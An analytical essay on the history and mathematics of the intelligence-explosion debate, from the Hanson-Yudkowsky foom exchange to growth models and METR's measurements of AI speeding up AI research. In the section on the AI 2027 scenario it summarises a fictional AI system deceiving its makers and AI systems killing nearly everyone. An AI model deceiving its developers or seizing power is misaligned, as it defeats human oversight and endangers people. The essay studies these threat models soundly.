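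The archive supports Yudkowsky's account of his own conversion. He wrote in 2008 that he had still wanted to charge ahead after he took up the question of machine goals, and his exchange with Leitl shows him doing so. The wording of the later texts is less reliable, and the edited versions would mislead a historian trying to date the community's vocabulary. In the original 2008 blog post, "the Singularity has a fallback strategy", but in the edited version "the intelligence explosion" has one. The edited version also has Yudkowsky promising in 2001 that MIRI will soon start coding, twelve years before the institute took that name.

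Others on SL4 doubted that the builder's good intentions would matter. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard criticised the institute sharply for dismissing government regulation and trusting that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest and safest researchers. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by rich organisations, and that companies would give those AIs the goal of profit whatever the researchers wanted. He expected the dangerous systems to be the ones that formed close personal relations with huge numbers of people. He argued that only a strong public movement for regulation could change this. His opponents were then planning to build such an AI with a small charity, and his forecast of who would own the machines was much better than theirs.

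### Kurzweil and the three schools

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the singularity famous, though he hardly discussed the machines' goals. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he plotted the computing power that $1,000 would buy since about 1900, through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microchips. The curve rose exponentially throughout, because whenever one technology reached its limits another took over. Kurzweil extended it to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He expected people to merge with the machines rather than lose to them.

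Maisonneuve's 2010 report on the movement, *The Intelligent Universe*, described Kurzweil's readers as sitting "right on the elbow" of this curve. An exponential curve has no elbow, because the point where it seems to bend moves with the scale of the vertical axis. If something doubles every year, its graph looks flat and then suddenly steep wherever the graph ends. People in 1950 would also have seen themselves on the elbow. Kurzweil's data are decent evidence that computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, but they don't show whether something special is about to happen.

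Yudkowsky had complained on SL4 that Kurzweil was selling steady progress "under the brand name of the 'Singularity'". In a September 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, he distinguished three schools of thought about the Singularity, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

- Accelerating change, Kurzweil's school: technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, which allow people to predict when AI will arrive.
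- The event horizon, Vinge's school: minds better than ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about it.
- The intelligence explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself: smarter minds can make still smarter minds. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

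He argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Extending today's trends to 2099, for example, means making a prediction, which Vinge's school rules out. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which the explosion school denies.

The nuclear comparison makes Good's missing assumption exact. If each improvement triggers 0.5 others on average, one initial improvement leads to two in total, counting itself. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above the total has no limit. But the comparison leaves out how long each round takes. A nuclear bomb explodes because its rounds last a tiny fraction of a second. If each improvement triggers 1.01 others and each round takes a year, the yearly number of improvements doubles only about every seventy years.

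Despite these differences, Kurzweil joined the institute, first as an adviser and then on its board. Maisonneuve judged that both sides benefited, because Kurzweil gained a link to the activists and the institute gained his fame and connections, including the investor Peter Thiel. A single exciting word was better for raising money than the clear distinctions that helped the argument.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a lone project

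Members of the lists had disagreed from the start about how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Yudkowsky reported in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, a message from 2000, that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected an AI's intelligence to rise slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky (2001) called the slow scenario "silly" in *Re: making microsingularities*. He could not believe that machines would reach human level and stay there for fifty years. This was a caricature of the slow view, and he encountered a much stronger version in 2008.

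Hanson and Yudkowsky were by then writing on the same blog, Overcoming Bias. Their debate ran for months, and the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists a live rematch at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011 and a book in 2013. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the sound of AI taking off. Both men expected AI to transform the world very quickly, but they disagreed about whether one small project could do it alone. Hanson later described the scenario he doubted in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted: a small team finds a big innovation in AI design, uses it to find several more, and soon has an AI more effective than the rest of the world combined at key tasks of theft or innovation.

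Yudkowsky gave his best case in *Hard Takeoff*, in December 2008. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, but humans went to the moon, which suggests that a mind can become far more powerful when it gains one last component. Computing power had also far outpaced anyone's understanding of how to make computers think, so a single discovery might put a great deal of idle computing power to use at once. Finally, an AI that rewrites itself follows a different growth equation. A quantity improved from outside at a constant rate *m* grows linearly, *y* = *mt*, but if the quantity drives its own improvement, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and it grows exponentially.

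He argued that such a process would either fizzle out or accelerate rapidly. It would keep pace with human affairs only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a possibility he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". He thought past technological progress was a bad guide to what happens when the researcher improves too, because human brains had stayed the same while their tools improved.

One reader replied that nothing in the equation picks out a keyhole, because *m* can take any value. Feedback changes the shape of the curve, but the speed depends on *m*. At 5% a year, for example, $100 grows to $200 in twenty years if the owner sets the interest aside, and to about $265 if the owner reinvests it. Yudkowsky never estimated *m*. He answered that the range of speeds a human would find manageable is tiny compared with all possible speeds. But another reader, Phil Goetz, pointed out that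 the first self-improving machines will run on human-built chips in a human economy. Their early speed is therefore unlikely to be a random draw from all possible speeds.

A third reader, who signed as luzr, made what now looks like the best prediction in the thread. Luzr wrote that the code of a working AI would probably be short and already well optimised, while the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients that were very hard to improve by inspection. This describes today's neural networks, whose owners improve them mainly by training new ones. Training takes time, chips and electricity, and a machine cannot avoid those requirements by rewriting itself.

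Hanson's (2008) best argument, in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, was historical. He counted three great accelerations, which came with humans, farming and industry, and thought them similar in size. He argued that if Yudkowsky were right that changes to the process of innovation itself matter most, human culture should have produced a much larger jump than farming or industry did, and writing and science should have caused farming and industry. Hanson thought it more likely that farming had led to writing. He added that a system able to redesign itself need not have "the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

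In *Economics Of The Singularity*, also published in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson explained why a single team seldom pulls far ahead. He gave the example of a tractor, which has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them usually makes the whole only slightly better. He still expected another acceleration, perhaps from machine copies of human brains, after which the world economy might double every week to month. He expected many firms to share the growth.

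Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of deriving testable predictions from his theory. He said he was measuring the speed at which knowledge improves, and that population and output were poor measures of it. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. This was a fair demand, because an argument that no past evidence could count against deserves less confidence than Yudkowsky had in his.

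Neither man's predictions have held up very well since. Several companies with many thousands of employees now build AI systems of similar ability, which fits Hanson's picture better than the idea of a small team in a basement. But Hanson expected progress to come from a great many separate tools, and instead a few general methods for training neural networks on huge amounts of data have worked for language, images and code. He also expected copies of human brains, which have not arrived.

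### Christiano's gradual takeoff

In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his writing to LessWrong, which became the main home of these arguments. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought them to a far larger public. By 2018 Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, was the leading advocate of gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how Christiano took over from Hanson.

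Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) gave the dispute a definition that people could check. In a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this requires growth of about 19% a year over the four years, against roughly 3% now. Christiano expected an intelligence explosion, but he thought there would be warning before it came.

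His main argument was that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it. The mediocre one will already be worth a great deal of money, so companies will build, use and improve it, and the world will have changed a lot by the time the excellent one arrives. On the comparison with chimpanzees, he argued that evolution was never selecting for the ability to develop technology, so the ability looked sudden when it appeared as a side effect of other changes. AI companies aim at useful abilities from the start, so they will probably make the gains gradually.

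MIRI published long exchanges between the two men in November 2021. Yudkowsky replied that economic output was a poor way to see AI coming. Regulation, habit and slow institutions could keep early systems from affecting output much, while their successors became dangerous inside a laboratory. Alexander summed up this view by joking that measuring takeoff by economic output will work well if someone can price whatever the machines make after wiping out humanity. Yudkowsky had also come to think that ordinary human research might produce a big enough leap before machines improved themselves at all.

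Christiano and Yudkowsky put numbers on one of their disagreements. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. The result favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one, which should barely change a firm opinion. It is also evidence about how fast AI improves rather than whether it improves smoothly, since progress can be both fast and smooth.

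Whether takeoff is sudden or gradual matters for the companies. The first project to reach a sudden takeoff may determine the whole outcome, and it gets only one attempt. A few months' lead will count for less if takeoff is gradual, and there will be time to notice mistakes.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had posted a similar forecast on LessWrong in 2021. He then joined OpenAI, and left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The scenario brought the forum's idea of an intelligence explosion to a mass audience. US Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it.

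In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, which together equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Progress in AI methods becomes only about four times faster, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. By September the next system makes a year's worth of progress every week, but it is found to be deceiving its makers. OpenBrain must choose between pausing and keeping its lead over a Chinese rival that is two months behind.

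*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the company continues development because it fears falling behind China, and AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and successfully retrains its systems, but a small committee ends up with enormous power. The first ending challenges the argument that a careful country or company must stay ahead, because the effort to stay ahead leads to the deaths.

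AI 2027 includes bottlenecks, which makes it more realistic than Yudkowsky's early accounts, and it gives dates, so events can prove it wrong. Its authors called 2027 the single most likely year for the events they described, though their median estimates were later. The detail may make the whole story seem more likely than it is. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about a 35% chance of happening.

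A physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the forecast behind the scenario in June 2025. In one version of the model, each doubling in the length of task that AI can do takes 10% less time than the one before. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, ten times as long as the first doubling takes. The curve therefore reaches infinity on a fixed date, however little AI can do today. The forecasters had some reasons for expecting doublings to speed up, but titotal thought those reasons far too weak to support this particular curve.

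### From the forums to the companies

The institute that warned about superintelligence also helped people trying to build it find money. Thiel funded the institute and backed the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that drew more than nine hundred people in 2009, with Chalmers among the speakers. Legg's doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence had won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Legg and Hassabis used the 2010 Summit to reach Thiel, who then supplied about £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million.

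Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested in DeepMind. In a 2011 interview that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, published, he said he knew little of the institute's research, but that it was the first group to bring the problem of making AI friendly to his attention. He said that pointing out this problem was "by far" its most important contribution. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first investment round, of $124 million.

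His interviewer was Holden Karnofsky, who went on to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Christiano, both of whom then worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. According to George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, Open Philanthropy also paid for a research project by Hanson, a leading sceptic.

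Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this because Yudkowsky wanted OpenAI to stop. His statement is therefore weaker evidence than the investment records, though it is consistent with them on DeepMind.

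These records show that people who believed in superintelligence met through the movement and funded some of the first companies to pursue it, but not that those companies would never have existed otherwise. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for several hundred times Thiel's first investment, and the technical advances that attracted Google came largely from university research on neural networks. The movement's money mattered most before 2012, when hardly any other investor would fund work on AGI. Yudkowsky had warned in public since 2008 that people who hear about the danger often conclude that they should build superintelligence first, though it would be odd to blame him for what the founders did with his introductions.

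### Two histories of the movement

*"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) takes its title from an essay Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager. Taillandier studied mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence, and found three conceptions of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. They involve three ideas of what drives history: the unlimited liberty of individuals who remake themselves with technology, the power of markets to organise knowledge, and the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. She places all three in liberals' efforts after the Second World War to rethink their own future.

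Taillandier's categories help to explain who took which side. Hanson's picture of many firms growing together through trade belongs with the market conception. Effective altruists who weigh the interests of everyone who might ever live fit the conception based on adding up interests. The Extropians, with their interest in freezing bodies and redesigning themselves, fit the first conception best. Taillandier describes the three conceptions as partly in conflict, so people on the same email list could want opposite things from the same machine.

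The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a more unified account in "The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that shaping the very long-run future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share members, funders and a vision of utopia, and that they descend from Anglo-American eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres also point to attitudes within the movements. The Extropians archive contains a racist email about intelligence from the mid-1990s, which Bostrom repudiated in 2023.

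They conclude from this that the race for AGI serves an ideology more than any practical need. They want engineers to build systems with a defined purpose instead, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. The argument about testing is a good one, and it doesn't depend on their claims about Huxley.

Critics say that the bundle oversimplifies. The sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, answering an early version of the argument in 2023, objected that it reads like a conspiracy theory and ignores the socialists in transhumanism's past. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* (2024) that the label groups together people who disagree deeply. The record of the forums supports Brennan on the point most relevant here, since Yudkowsky now wants to stop AGI while Altman is building it. A bundle that includes both men cannot explain why either acts as he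 does. Gebru and Torres can correctly answer that both still treat superintelligence as the event on which everything depends, but sharing that forecast does not give the two men a shared aim.

The belief's ancestry is relevant to judging it only if the present reasons for it still rely on inherited ideas. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed much of the statistics of correlation, but nobody rejects a drug trial for that reason, because the mathematics does not depend on their eugenics. The case of the intelligence explosion is less clear, because early eugenicists did a great deal to spread the habit of ranking all minds on one scale, and Good's argument uses such a scale. That history and Good's own hopes for specially bred geniuses are reasons to examine the scale. But Chalmers's version of the argument also works with a specific ability such as programming,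 and in that form it does not draw on theories of human breeding.

Where people got the idea matters when their agreement is used as evidence for it. If the founders of three companies had reached the same conclusion through separate research, their agreement would be fairly good evidence, but it is closer to one opinion than to three if they all got the idea from one mailing list and its successors. Hinton and Bengio spent decades working on neural networks in universities before they began to warn about superintelligence in 2023, so their agreement adds more than another LessWrong reader's would.

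## Mathematical models and measurements of AI improving AI

Equations can at least show what would have to be true for an intelligence explosion to be possible. Ray Solomonoff wrote down the first ones in 1985, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a simple version of them in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The equations model the speed explosion that Chalmers later described, in which AI systems take over the research that keeps computing speed doubling, and each doubling halves the time to the next.

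Yudkowsky used the same series in "Staring into the Singularity" (1996), an essay he wrote as a teenager. In the series, computing speed doubles after 24 months, then after 12, 6, 3 and so on, with the total approaching 48 months. This depends on every doubling taking the same amount of research. If each one took twice as much work as the last, the extra speed would only offset the extra work, and computing speed would keep doubling every two years.

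Hans Moravec found that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if speed does not double with each generation. If the second generation is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the fourth sixteen times, and so on, the total time is about 39 months. If they are only two, three and four times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

### From speed to intelligence

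These calculations concern computing speed, and Chalmers applied the same reasoning to intelligence in his proportionality thesis. If each generation improves on the last by the same percentage and takes the same time, growth is exponential, but it can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years.

In "Can Intelligence Explode?" (2012), Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, asked what it would mean for intelligence to explode. If a virtual society and everything in it ran faster and faster, its members would notice no change, though people outside would see them speed up. Hutter also considered whether intelligence might have an upper limit. An agent that already makes the best possible use of its information cannot become more intelligent by running faster.

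Bostrom's formula in *Superintelligence* (2014) sets the rate at which intelligence grows equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The formula is true by definition, so any prediction has to come from assumptions about how the two quantities change.

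If a system does its own design work and its effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially as long as recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it, stays constant. To get faster growth, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one unit. In his example, people working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. Thorstad reports that once the system contributes too, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

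Those figures follow from the equation d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(1 + *I*), where *I* is intelligence and starts at 1. Inside the brackets, the 1 is people's constant effort and the *I* is the system's own effort. The *I* outside the brackets comes from the assumption that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Without that assumption, the equation gives exponential growth instead of an explosion.

Bostrom concluded from such curves that superintelligence would most likely emerge over minutes, hours or days, or else over months or years. He thought that on either timescale a single project could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

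### The current model

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so most recent models use software efficiency, written *A*, instead. When *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work of the same quality, which is why Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". These models are conservative in one respect, because AI systems could also spend time making their successors more intelligent.

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described how research output depends on the number of researchers and on what they have already discovered. It has two important exponents:

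- λ (lambda) is the exponent on research effort. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.8, twice as many researchers produce about 1.74 times as much.
- β (beta) is the exponent for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth that a given effort produces by about 29%.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. The supply of AI labour is then proportional to *A*, so each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by a factor of 2 to the power λ and lowers it by a factor of 2 to the power β. Writing *s* for λ − β:

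percentage growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^*s*

Here *c* is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Each doubling takes 2^(−*s*) times as long as the one before, so small differences in *s* lead to very different futures.

| *s* | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4 | 56 months | Reaches infinity after about 64 months |
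| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 months | Grows exponentially forever |
| −0.3 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 | About 30 years | Keeps growing, ever more slowly |

At *s* = 0.3, the first thousandfold gain takes 56 months, the second takes seven months and the third takes less than one.

Researchers more often report returns to research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In this model *r* is λ divided by β, so it is above 1 exactly when *s* is above 0. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, *s* is 0.3 and *r* is 1.6. With the two values swapped, *s* is −0.3 and *r* is about 0.6. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + *s*, which also crosses 1 at the same point.)

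An *r* above 1 does not necessarily mean a sudden explosion. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 but *s* is only 0.1. Each doubling then takes 7% less time than the last, and a process that starts with a 12-month doubling takes about 15 years to reach infinity.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6 in "How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" (2025). The geometric midpoint of that range is 1.2. They also allowed for a jump in speed when AI takes over the research and for a limit on how efficient software can be. They gave about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

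The 60% figure is an informed guess. The range for *r* includes values at which progress dies away and values at which it keeps accelerating. The evidence on *r* comes largely from research done by people, in fields such as computer vision, and nobody knows how well it applies to research done by AI.

The model also leaves out the chips that AI researchers need to run experiments, which are likely to limit progress. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips may not get a thousand times as much done. If labour and experiments each account for half of research effort, the exponent on labour falls from 0.8 to 0.4. With β still at 0.5, *s* drops from 0.3 to −0.1, and the model predicts a slowdown instead of an explosion. More efficient software would partly make up for this, since it allows more experiments on the same chips.

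### How long each round takes

In a smooth equation, each improvement helps with the next one immediately, but a company has to finish training a model before the model can help design its successor. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. He shows that if it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so the machines' capability stays finite no matter how much each round adds.

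If *s* = 0.3 and training a new model always takes three months, then after about 49 months the equation gives doubling times shorter than a single training run, so from then on it describes feedback that could not happen. By then, software efficiency has risen 128-fold.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades to design, and a better method for the main stage of training takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the software that surrounds it, but that software is a small part of what makes the system good at research, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out if nothing else changed.

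He considers a different course more plausible. Progress starts at the pace of human researchers, speeds up as AI takes over their work, settles at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and levels off as it nears some limit. In this scenario, growth is faster than exponential only while AI is taking over the research.

His results also imply that an explosion is harder to detect. Suppose an AI system's abilities grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the standard equation, growth rates can rise like this only if abilities will become infinite in a finite time. But if the rate just keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, that never happens. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future curve, which nobody can measure in advance.

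### Thorstad's objections

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the world's population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. A little over eight billion people were alive on that day. Population growth had slowed because people began having fewer children, which the equation did not account for. Thorstad uses this forecast to argue that a good fit to past growth is weak evidence about the future.

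Thorstad thinks the growth of machine intelligence will slow down, mainly because ideas get harder to find. His best example is computer chips, because advocates of the singularity have so often relied on them. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the research needed to do so rose eighteenfold. Thorstad uses this against Bostrom, who had assumed that the research effort stayed roughly constant.

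The eighteenfold rise weakens the argument less than it seems to. It happened over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the last. In Solomonoff's series, the AI researchers become twice as fast with each doubling. If each doubling also takes 14% more research, the total grows from 48 months to about 56. Thorstad also concludes that chips have become harder to improve in Bostrom's sense, but they have only become harder to double. Bostrom's formula measures the effort needed per unit of capacity, which has fallen enormously because a recent doubling adds vastly more transistors than one in 1971 did.

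Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is stronger. Faster thinking would speed up chip research but not the construction of chip factories, which cost billions of dollars each. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms. Davidson and other advocates now concentrate on software because improving it requires no new factories. That leaves experiments as the most serious bottleneck, and modelers have to guess how important they are.

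Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. A post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) expresses this idea as a rival equation, in which a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Under this equation, a machine of intelligence 1,000,000 improves only twice as fast as one of intelligence 1,000, and its growth over time is barely more than linear.

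Ord replies that whether growth is "linear" or "exponential" depends on the scale. A chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength, measured by the odds of winning, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against any fixed opponent grow exponentially. If ratings followed CITP's equation, the odds would grow faster than exponentially. But the machine would not become infinitely strong in finite time on either scale, so CITP's equation does rule out the most extreme explosions.

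Thorstad shows that Chalmers and Bostrom did not justify their growth assumptions. Bostrom suggested, for instance, that a machine might improve rapidly by reading the whole Library of Congress, and Thorstad replies that humanity has already had the library. Thorstad also says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. His evidence does not support this, because none of his objections includes an estimate of *r*, and diminishing returns are compatible with an *r* above 1.

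### Naam's objection from present data

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) wrote that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is today just to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, today's is then between 0.1 and 0.2. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, an initial improvement of 1 would grow to a total of between 1.11 and 1.25 before the effect died out.

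Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, lists Naam's main arguments. According to data from OpenAI, AI can automate only short stretches of research. Each gain in ability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

Naam's figure uses the model in "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", a 2026 paper by nine economists. Readers can explore the model as a game in Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*. Two of the nine work at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, and are much less sure than Naam about what the model implies. In a research note, METR (2026) describes its estimates of the model's parameters as very loose and a first draft. Naam's conclusion depends heavily on the least certain parameter, which is how much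 a more capable AI system speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. METR also reviews possible bottlenecks in data, chips and experiments, finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to sceptics like Naam by pointing to mathematics. In a passage Smith quotes, he recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel thinks models will make similar progress in AI research because a computer can check the answers there too, which lets models practise thousands of times. The comparison works well for making a training program run faster, since the speed can be timed, but less well for deciding which line of research to follow for the next year. Patel accepts part of the sceptics' case, and in *Responding to objections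 to recursive self-improvement* (2026) says that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas took a position between the two. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each further step cost more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. An explosion requires each step to arrive sooner than the last, and rising costs make that difficult unless AI also does more and more of the work.

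### Measuring what AI can do

The best-known measurement of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR's researchers first timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to find the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%.

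The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that models become too capable for the existing tasks to measure. Ord noted in August 2026 that the longest tasks in METR's set took people 16 hours, and that METR did not think the set could measure longer horizons.

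The measured trend can depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. An apparent acceleration of that size could therefore come from a change in tasks, so testing for a real one requires comparing models on the same set.

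A model could have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely intelligent. If a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it has even odds of finishing a task of about 69 hours. Halving that chance doubles the horizon to about 138 hours, and the horizon goes to infinity as the chance goes to zero. Ord points out that a model could reach that point on the kind of task METR uses and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

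### Measuring the research itself

Some measurements of AI's contribution to research are more direct. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still implies a large gain. If people's other work were a strict bottleneck and had taken up half their time, no coding tool could have more than doubled the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers can put much of the extra code to use. Kwa concluded, on standard economic assumptions, that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers.

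Kwa's inference holds only if each line of code is as good as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. A reader replying on LessWrong suggested that when code is easier to produce, a company can test more ideas without finding good ones more often. The eightfold rise would then come largely from failed experiments that nobody would have run before.

Surveys of staff are also hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that it offered little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

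The share of research that AI systems carry out is also a poor guide to the speed-up. If they did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only a third faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if AI's share includes a lot of work that was not worth doing when people had to do it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

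The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, chips, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

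METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR based the estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

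Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Ord's point about scales also applies here, because nobody knows whether one point on the index means the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024.

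METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had probably mattered in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be multiplying its rate of progress by about 1.7.

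Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems.

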